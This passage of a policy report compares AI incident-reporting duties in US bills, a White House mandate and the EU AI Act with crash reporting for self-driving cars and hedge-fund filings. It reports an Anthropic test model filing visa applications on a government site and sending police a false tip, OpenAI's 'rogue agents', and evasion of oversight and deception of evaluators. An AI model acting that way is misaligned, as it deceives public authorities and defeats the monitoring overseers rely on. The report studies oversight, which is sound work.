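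The first federal discussion draft of 2026, June's Great American AI Act, had a larger gap because it applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, called this the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was worth $32 billion and had published almost nothing about its work.

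Governments can reduce the problem by getting the same facts from someone other than the developer. The 2023 order covered owners of computing clusters, which are hard to hide. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would also have placed duties on providers of computing power, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only to developers. A cloud provider's records could show that a customer had probably crossed the threshold, although they would not show what the resulting model could do.

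Employees can also alert officials. SB 53 protects certain staff who report dangers, but CSIS found no such protection in the RAISE Act. A register will miss companies that believe, or prefer to believe, that they are below the threshold.

### The White House demand of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the White House announced a much broader duty. Its Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials President Trump had chosen to lead his AI policy, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). Until then, the administration had described its approach to AI companies as voluntary.

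The statement did not define an incident or give a time limit for reporting one "immediately". It cited no statute and did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report. It referred to a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, which appears to be the accord that they signed in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". A court would probably need a firmer legal basis than that to fine a company.

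Companies still have reasons to comply. The force's leaders include the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, whose agency was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. A developer that hides an incident from the force therefore risks trouble with officials who have legal powers or influence over government contracts. The force can apply this pressure quickly, but companies cannot predict how it will do so, and it has no obligation to treat them alike.

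The force also demanded that Anthropic inform the affected organisations and the public, which SB 53 does not require. Under SB 53, a developer reports to a state office, which has no duty to warn the victim. Victims need to know early so they can repair the damage. In the Hugging Face case, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the victim published its account five days before OpenAI did.

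Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Michael is to build a reporting system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October, but its members did not discuss any new laws or rules there. It has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. By early December it had told developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

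The reporting system may not survive for long if it never gets a legal basis. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022 to investigate major hacks, also rested on an executive order and had no subpoena power. It produced a respected report on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dissolved it by memo, while it was still investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

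### The visa applications and the deadlines

Anthropic's disclosure, which prompted the White House statement, shows how differently these duties would work in practice. One of the company's test models applied for non-immigrant visas through a public form on the State Department's website, once in May 2026 and 19 times in August. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October. A department official told Curi and colleagues that staff had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any system. Philadelphia police also said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder.

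The table shows how each deadline applies to the visa applications if Anthropic discovered them on 30 September, the latest date that fits the official account. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act are bills in Congress, and the RAISE Act was not yet in force.

| Rule | Would it cover the applications? | When the deadline starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not | On discovery; 15 days | 15 October |
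| New York RAISE Act | Probably not | 72 hours | About 3 October |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Arguable | On reasonable belief; 72 hours | 3 October |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Depends on rules not yet written | On knowledge or reasonable belief; 7 days | 7 October |
| White House demand | Yes | Not stated | "Immediately" |

SB 53 would not cover the applications because they caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage. Its deception trigger does not seem to fit either, because officials called the model's use of government systems a fraud on the government and did not mention any deception of Anthropic. The RAISE Act has a similar definition, so it should not cover the applications either. So the only reporting law in force did not require Anthropic to tell any government that its model had repeatedly applied for American visas.

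If SB 53 had covered the case, a report on 8 October would have met its 15-day deadline as long as Anthropic made the discovery on 23 September or later. The same report would have missed the AI Incident Reporting Act's deadline by at least one day and the FRONTIER Act's by at least five.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the answer depends on the phrase "loss of control", which the bill does not define. *Congress moves at tech pace* reads it to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment. The visa model may not have done so, since it used a public form. A company lawyer could argue that the model misused access it already had, and that Anthropic could have switched it off at any time. An official could reply that a developer has lost control of a model that sends false applications to a government without anyone's knowledge. The official has the better argument if the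 aim is to learn about dangerous behaviour early, but a company facing a daily fine would probably contest it.

None of these deadlines would have required the company to report the May application before late September, because they all depend on what the company knows. More than four months passed between the first application and its discovery, but the report followed only about one to two weeks later. A company that monitors its models poorly therefore gets more time to report than one that monitors them well. The FRONTIER Act is slightly stricter, because its deadline starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, even if its lawyers are still debating how to classify the event.

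American health privacy rules deal with this problem by treating a data breach as discovered on the day a hospital would have known about it with reasonable diligence. None of the AI rules in the table clearly does the same. Such a standard would give developers a stronger reason to search their logs, though officials would need access to those logs to prove a company should have noticed.

### Investigative power in the federal bills

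Proposals in Congress have moved quickly towards shorter deadlines and wider definitions. The Great American AI Act would have given developers 15 days to report an incident. Seven weeks after that draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would cut the deadline to 72 hours. Under the bill, unauthorised access to model weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and every company above 10^26 operations would have to report, whatever its revenue.

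Getting information beyond the first report is harder. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to give the event's date, explain why it qualifies and say whether it involved internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could add to this list by regulation. But *Congress moves at tech pace* found no power to issue subpoenas or demand documents, so an official who doubted a report could request more information but not compel it. The post contrasts this with aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas when it investigates crashes.

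The bill makes up for some of this through private inspectors. Every large developer would need an annual audit by an auditor with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. A "very large" developer, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess it continuously. At least every six months, that organisation would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. It would also have to disclose any limits on its access. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would qualify as "very large".

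Officials might still see less than the inspectors do. One passage in the FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the annual audit. Another requires a developer that redacts any publication to send the Under Secretary the full version. The government should therefore receive the full audit, but a company that wanted to withhold it could cite the first passage.

The bill forbids knowingly false statements in the public reports that accompany new models, but not in incident reports or the quarterly summaries of internal risk. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, so a company that invented test results would still risk prosecution. A summary that misled the agency without an outright lie would be harder to punish.

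The bill also leaves part of the jurisdiction problem unsolved. Its public register and quarterly summaries apply only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a company with billions of dollars but no customers would be exempt from both. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power.

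The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a House bill sponsored by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is narrower but would give officials more power to investigate. A summary by the legislation tracker PRIA, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, lists subpoenas and penalties of up to $2 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Reportable events would include attempts to evade oversight or deceive evaluators, stolen weights, and signs that a model can automate AI research in ways that threaten security. The Commerce Department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, according to Moran's office in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*.

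Moran's bill would cover models above a capability threshold set by the Commerce Department, rather than a compute threshold. This targets dangerous models more directly, since a model's size doesn't reliably indicate how dangerous it is. But it also makes it harder for officials to tell which developers fall under their jurisdiction. They can sometimes estimate a company's computing power from its chips and electricity use, but they usually learn what an unreleased model can do only from the developer's own tests.

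### Secrecy in the federal bills

Moran's bill offers companies more protection in return for their reports. According to PRIA, the reports would be exempt from public disclosure, and submitting them would not waive trade secret protection or the confidentiality of legal advice. Material that a company created solely for a report could not be used against it in a civil, criminal or administrative case. This should make engineers more willing to write down what went wrong. The protection would not cover logs and emails that existed before the report, so a company could not keep evidence out of a case by attaching it to a report.

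The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to restrict reports to staff with a specific need to know. It also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports, including the quarterly summaries of internal risk. An attorney general who opts in could sue over violations, so a report that the Under Secretary ignored might still lead to action by California or New York. But if all fifty states opted in, the government would have to protect descriptions of unreleased models in fifty more offices, some of which have little experience with such material. Companies would also know that each report might go directly to an official who could sue them.

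The sponsors had a reason to include the states, because the July text would have replaced state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Their summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws it would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) had warned of similar effects from the June draft. Trahan's later revision of the FRONTIER Act no longer overrides stronger state laws, according to Hashim and colleagues, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Developers could therefore have to report one incident to the federal government and several states, under different definitions and deadlines.

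### Licences and resident officials

Two newer proposals rely less on companies to disclose information themselves. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. It would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The company would have to persuade officials to approve the model, so withholding information would delay its release. The incentive to disclose is weaker for a model that the company does not intend to release. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as in the revised FRONTIER Act.

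The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. If this worked as intended, officials would not have to wait for a developer to notice strange behaviour in a test model, classify it as an incident and report it. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models among the bill's provisions, and describes the bill as a minimum that states could exceed.

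Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI draft the strongest of the three bills, partly because it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve. They mainly object that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Staffing could be as serious a problem. Commenting in June on an earlier proposal for compulsory CAISI tests, the Institute for Security and Technology warned that the requirement would be meaningful only if the agency could keep up with every frontier release. That proposal let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline. The SAFE AI draft would let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous release, but the Secretary would still depend on evaluators who understood the models they were testing.

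These bills will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Even if the next Congress passed the SAFE AI draft on its first day and kept the draft's timetable, most of the requirements would not apply until mid-2028.

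## The European Commission's power to demand documents and test models

The European Union already has several of the powers that members of Congress are still proposing. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, order changes and impose fines. Under the EU AI Act, a provider is a company that develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. By early December the Commission had sent formal questions to dozens of companies, but there was no public record of it using these powers to test a model, order a change or fine anyone.

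### Documents that providers must already hold

The Commission can ask for certain files because the Act makes companies create them. Article 53 requires every provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information about its model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes the principle that more sensitive information goes to fewer people, who must keep it confidential.

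Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says providers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. If officials ask about one of these older models, the company may not yet have written the required documents.

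A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. Signatories with the most advanced models write a safety framework and give the AI Office a Model Report for each model they put on the market. The report explains the model's risks and why the company considers them acceptable. The AI Office receives it in confidence, and the public sees at most a summary. The framework must also set out who in the company oversees, owns and monitors risk, and who provides assurance, according to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026). Officials should therefore know whose decisions to ask about.

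Model Reports are much more detailed than the short summaries California requires, but they are due only when a model reaches the market. Kwon and Casper found that the main document for internal models is the high-level framework, although signatories must report serious incidents at any stage. Signatories decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. They can also expect more trust from the Commission, and fewer and less detailed requests, than providers that don't sign.

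### From dialogue to a formal request

The AI Office usually starts by talking to the company. The Act allows a "structured dialogue" before a formal request but does not require one. In its FAQ *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and reserves its formal powers for when those dialogues are not enough. During the year before August 2026, when providers already had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them, it held such talks.

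Under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, officials can then formally request the documents required by Articles 53 and 55, or any additional information they need to assess compliance. The request must:

- state its legal basis and purpose
- specify the information required
- set a deadline
- indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

The Act sets no standard deadline like the FTC's 45 days, and a company can ask for more time. Its lawyers may respond on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write.

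*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently ignoring a request or answering it wrongly. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's main rules. Christoph gives a lower maximum for failures to answer requests properly, 1% or €7.5 million, but Article 101 makes no such distinction. For Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, far more than the FTC's daily penalty for ignoring a 6(b) order.

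Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that if a company does not answer a request, the Commission can send another, and that the company risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

### How the scientific panel can prompt a request

The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 to advise the AI Office. Its members can ask the Commission to demand information from a provider on their behalf. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, the panel member leading a task needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 people if all the seats are filled. That member must also show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide once it considers the application complete.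 If it agrees, only the lead member and the colleagues assigned to the task may read the provider's answer.

The panel can also issue a "qualified alert" by majority vote. It can do so when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The AI Office again has two weeks to respond, and it may close the alert without acting. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, but there is no public record of an alert or a panel request.

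An Article 91 request has a narrower purpose than a 6(b) order, because the Commission must link its questions to compliance with the AI Act. For example, it could not normally use Article 91 to examine the cloud contracts in the FTC's partnerships study. The closest European equivalent to a 6(b) study is probably a request on behalf of the panel, whose tasks include developing better ways to evaluate models. But the Commission can use the answers to an Article 91 request to fine a company and, unlike the FTC, does not need clearance to question ten or more companies.

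### Testing a model

*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. To investigate systemic risks, the Office does not have to show that a request for documents has failed.

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and source code, but the Commission interpreted this broadly in the rules it adopted in July, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. It may also ask for the model weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. It can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Each decision requesting access must specify the tools, components,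 conditions and deadline, and may set a minimum connection speed so that the provider cannot hinder the tests.

The Commission can require the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's tests. A provider that could read the testers' prompts might learn which dangers worried officials and train its next model to pass the tests.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff, and any contracts with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts could count against some of the most experienced testers, because developers often hire outside evaluators. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The experts must keep what they see confidential and have suitable security. A provider can object to an expert but cannot veto the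 appointment.

### Corrective measures and fines

If officials find a breach or a serious systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to comply, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case if there is initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious harm. These market restrictions would have little effect on a model that a developer uses only internally.

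Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may not exceed 50 pages. When setting the amount, the Commission takes into account the company's commitments under the code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, though each new request for information restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years.

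### What officials must keep secret

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, and anyone else who helps to apply the Act, to protect trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information. It also requires authorities to request only data that is strictly necessary, protect it against cyberattacks and delete it when they no longer need it. Recital 167 adds national security and the integrity of legal proceedings to the interests that confidentiality should protect.

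This duty applies to the people who receive the information. It does not entitle a provider to refuse a request because the answer contains a trade secret, and neither Article 91 nor Article 92 makes an exception for trade secrets.

Confidential information is harder to protect once the Commission accuses a company of a breach, because the company has a right to see the evidence. The July rules generally let the company's outside lawyers and technical experts read the whole unredacted file, including documents from other firms, though the Commission can withhold especially sensitive ones. The lawyers and experts may not show the unredacted documents to their client. For example, if the file in a case against OpenAI contained Anthropic's security documents, OpenAI's outside experts might be able to read them, but its engineers could not.

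The Commission can ask a company to mark the information it considers secret, justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted copy. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as public. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then order disclosure, but must wait at least another week before releasing the information.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

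The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they included developers of the "most advanced" models. Some providers did not receive a request, she said, because her officials had already been in close contact with them.

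She said the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Many developers had published little or nothing about their training data, and some had not answered informal questions.

When journalists asked about OpenAI's rogue agents in September, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

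The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the cyberattacks that the FTC was also investigating. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, which the AI Office considered insufficient, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

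OpenAI and Anthropic both replied. In early December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. A fine could take much longer. Christoph notes that the Commission opened cases against social media companies within months of gaining similar powers over them, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

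### Doubts about the Commission's reach

OpenAI and Anthropic have a plausible argument that the Act does not cover the incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as the Future of Life Institute's annotated *Article 91* shows. Lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption covers testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

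The Commission has a stronger case if the company was testing a version of a model it already sold in Europe, because Article 55 would then apply to that model. Its case is weaker for a model that no customer has used. Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering some systems that companies put into service for their own use, and they read its scientific research exemption narrowly, but a model in a test environment may not be in service. The two companies have so far avoided a public dispute over this point by answering the questions, but a fine would probably bring it before the court.

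A developer could also keep a powerful model out of the EU. The Commission would then have little basis for demanding documents about it, even if an accident elsewhere could harm Europeans. In September the Commission declined to say which of the companies' model versions were available in the EU.

The Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and foreign providers generally need a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. Some firms have tried to split development and sales between different entities, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), but responsibility under the Act depends on who actually controls the model. Collecting a fine from a company with few European assets could be difficult, so the threat of losing European customers probably matters more.

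Providers can also challenge a request as unnecessary or disproportionate. This should stop officials from collecting model weights when a few test results would be enough, but it also makes a broad request hard to justify when officials do not yet know what a company is hiding. They can start with narrow questions and use gaps in the answers to justify broader ones, although this takes longer.

A provider's answer may be complete but still wrong. In November, civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what providers say about computing power and test results. They argued that the most demanding duties still depend on companies' own declarations. Article 92 gives the Commission the legal right to check these claims, but the Commission will need people who can do so. In June, only 40 of the AI Office's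 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

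## Compulsory reports from self-driving cars and private funds

Regulators in other industries have also had to rely on companies to report what officials could not see for themselves. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has made companies report crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes most of what it receives. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made advisers to hedge funds and other private funds report to financial regulators, who keep the reports almost entirely secret. Both industries were changing quickly when the reporting began, and both systems are still in use.

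### How the crash order works

Before 2021, NHTSA's information about these crashes was patchy and varied from one manufacturer to another. The agency could improve it without a new law because the Safety Act already let it make any person file reports or answer specific questions. It used this power to issue *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). It served the order on 108 companies, including carmakers, robotics firms and ride-hailing services, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

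Only companies that NHTSA names have to report. The agency can add newcomers, and it has excused a few companies that were doing no relevant work. Naming companies individually avoids much of the jurisdiction problem in American AI laws, but NHTSA has to know a company exists before naming it.

The order covers automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which can steer and control speed together but requires a human driver to stay attentive. For both, a company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds and the crash had serious results, such as a death, a trip to hospital, an inflated air bag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed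 away, and many less serious ones.

The deadline starts when a company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the allegation. This is stricter than the AI incident deadlines, because a company can't gain time by investigating slowly. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

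Early in 2025 there were rumours that the new administration would repeal the order. It kept the order but made it less demanding, as the law firm Sidley explained in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The table compares the previous rules with NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025.

| | Before June 2025 | Since June 2025 |
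|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes | Report in one day, update on the tenth day | Report in five days, update if there is new information |
| Minor automated driving crashes | No minimum damage | Monthly report if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or crashed alone |
| Months with no crashes | Report required | No report |
| Several companies involved in one crash | Each reports | Usually only one reports |
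| NHTSA's estimate of companies' yearly work | 31,319 hours | 19,208 hours |

Most of these changes removed paperwork that gave NHTSA little information. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that the new version dropped some useful reports and did little about companies that report too few crashes. In its May 2026 notice *Agency Information Collection Activities*, NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. It also said it was planning to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw.

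### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets that anyone can download. It removes personal information and lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. A company must mark the exact words it wants to protect in the written account and send NHTSA a justification. The words stay hidden until the agency's chief counsel rules on the claim.

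NHTSA avoids arguing over each report by settling in advance that everything else is public. It reasons that police records and existing crash databases already contain similar facts. But the written account is often the only way to learn what the driving system did. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026), Consumer Reports accepted that some technical details might be trade secrets but objected to companies redacting descriptions of crashes on public roads. Even state governments cannot get the redacted text from NHTSA.

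### What the reports made possible

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. In October 2024, for example, it opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after finding reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. The agency says reports on Level 2 systems alone have informed numerous investigations. Once it opens an investigation, it can demand more detailed records from the manufacturer and, if it finds a defect, seek a recall.

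The reports are much less useful for ranking companies by safety because they do not include the number of cars on the road or the distance they travelled. Suppose one company reports 40 crashes in 20 million miles and another reports 10 crashes in one million. The first has four times as many crashes but a fifth of the crash rate. Commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but it refused because it wanted the reports for early warning of defects and could request mileage during an investigation.

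Companies also differ in how many crashes they notice. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that accompanies the data, explains that some cars send detailed records to the manufacturer almost immediately, while others send very little. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so a manufacturer may never hear about a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A company with good monitoring can therefore look more dangerous than one with poor monitoring. AI incident counts would have the same flaw, because a developer that searched its models' logs carefully would find and report more misbehaviour than one that did not look. To compare developers fairly, officials would need to know how much each one uses its models and how closely it watches them.

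### The Cruise omission

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise knew about the dragging within hours. Cruise and GM later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with California's utilities commission. At 3:45 on the morning after the crash, a Cruise director told colleagues in a company chat that the car had moved with the pedestrian beneath it. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed any officials that day. Senior managers were preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision.

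Cruise staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed NHTSA. They had planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself", but the internet connection was poor and the officials did not see the end. NHTSA asked for a copy, which Cruise sent at 1:40 that afternoon. About an hour later, Cruise filed the one-day report that the order then required. The form called for a description of events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out everything the car had done after its first stop.

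A paralegal who did not know about the dragging had drafted the report. One of the two people who had to approve it, a deputy general counsel, had discussed the dragging before the NHTSA briefing. The paralegal then prepared the ten-day update, which no lawyer reviewed. He had asked colleagues for news about the incident and the pedestrian, and one replied that there was none, referring only to the pedestrian's medical condition. Cruise therefore told NHTSA that it had no updates.

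NHTSA discovered the dragging by watching the video. On 16 October it opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video on 3 October, but the officials remembered a version that ended when the car first stopped. A forensic search of the presenter's computer could not establish which version Cruise had shown. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permit, partly because of the omission. Cruise finally described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

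#### The penalties

Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, *NHTSA*, Associated Press, 2024). Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December the company announced that it would lay off about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

Under NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, about a year after the crash, Cruise paid $1.5 million and agreed to report every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety benchmarks. It also added missing details to four earlier crash reports, none of which involved a severe injury. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case in return for a $500,000 fine and three years of conditions, according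 to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

The two payments were small for a company owned by GM. Losing the permit probably mattered much more, because Cruise could not run driverless cars in California without it. Officials enforcing SB 53 have no comparable permit to suspend.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But its lawyers interviewed nobody at the agencies, and Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that they reported nothing about GM's internal discussions even though GM was also a client. Cruise's later admission to prosecutors is stronger evidence of the company's intent. Whether the omission was careless or deliberate,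 it would have misled an official reading the one-day report just as much.

### Catching what a report leaves out

NHTSA caught the omission because it had asked for the video as well as the report. Event reports from AI developers would be easier to check if they came with a similar record, such as a log of what a model did before, during and after an incident. Someone would also have to study the log. Quinn Emanuel thought California's officials had probably been shown the full video, or at least part of it, and several Cruise employees recalled that some of the officials had looked away in shock.

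Officials also need a way to find events that a company reported late or not at all. NHTSA compares the crash reports with police records, news stories and customer complaints. Two of the four incidents behind its Cruise investigation had appeared only on social media. NHTSA announced an audit in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), after noticing that many of the company's reports described crashes that were at least several months old.

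Some commenters wanted independent verification of every report, but NHTSA rejected the idea in 2026. It argued that verification would delay the first warning and that it could investigate doubtful cases itself. This is reasonable for crashes on public roads, where there are often witnesses, damaged vehicles and police officers. But an incident during internal deployment of an AI model may leave no evidence outside the developer's computers. Officials could accept a quick first report, but they would need a right to examine the logs afterwards.

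### What private funds report

Before the 2008 crisis, many hedge fund advisers did not have to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US regulator of investment markets. No agency had complete information on how much the funds had borrowed or which banks would lose money if the funds failed. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required more advisers to register and led to Form PF, which registered advisers file if they manage at least $150 million in private funds.

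The form covers each fund's size, borrowing, performance and types of investor. The largest hedge fund advisers also report their market positions, their lenders and how quickly they could sell their assets. They file every quarter, while most other advisers file once a year. Since December 2023, large hedge fund advisers have also had to report certain emergencies, such as extreme losses, within 72 hours.

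Funds earn money from strategies that rivals could copy or trade against, so Congress gave these filings special protection in section 204(b) of the Investment Advisers Act. Nobody can obtain them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC generally cannot be forced to disclose them. There are exceptions for:

- Congress, if it agrees to keep the information confidential
- federal agencies and the industry's self-regulatory bodies, for purposes within their jurisdiction
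- federal courts, in cases brought by the government or the SEC.

Agencies that receive the filings must protect them just as strictly. The SEC must also share them with the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of senior regulators, when the council needs them to assess risks to the financial system. The law does not give state regulators a similar right.

This protection covers the whole filing, so it avoids the disputes over individual documents that can arise in 6(b) studies. A similar rule for frontier developers might encourage fuller answers, but outsiders could not spot omissions the way they sometimes can in published crash reports.

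### Who uses the filings

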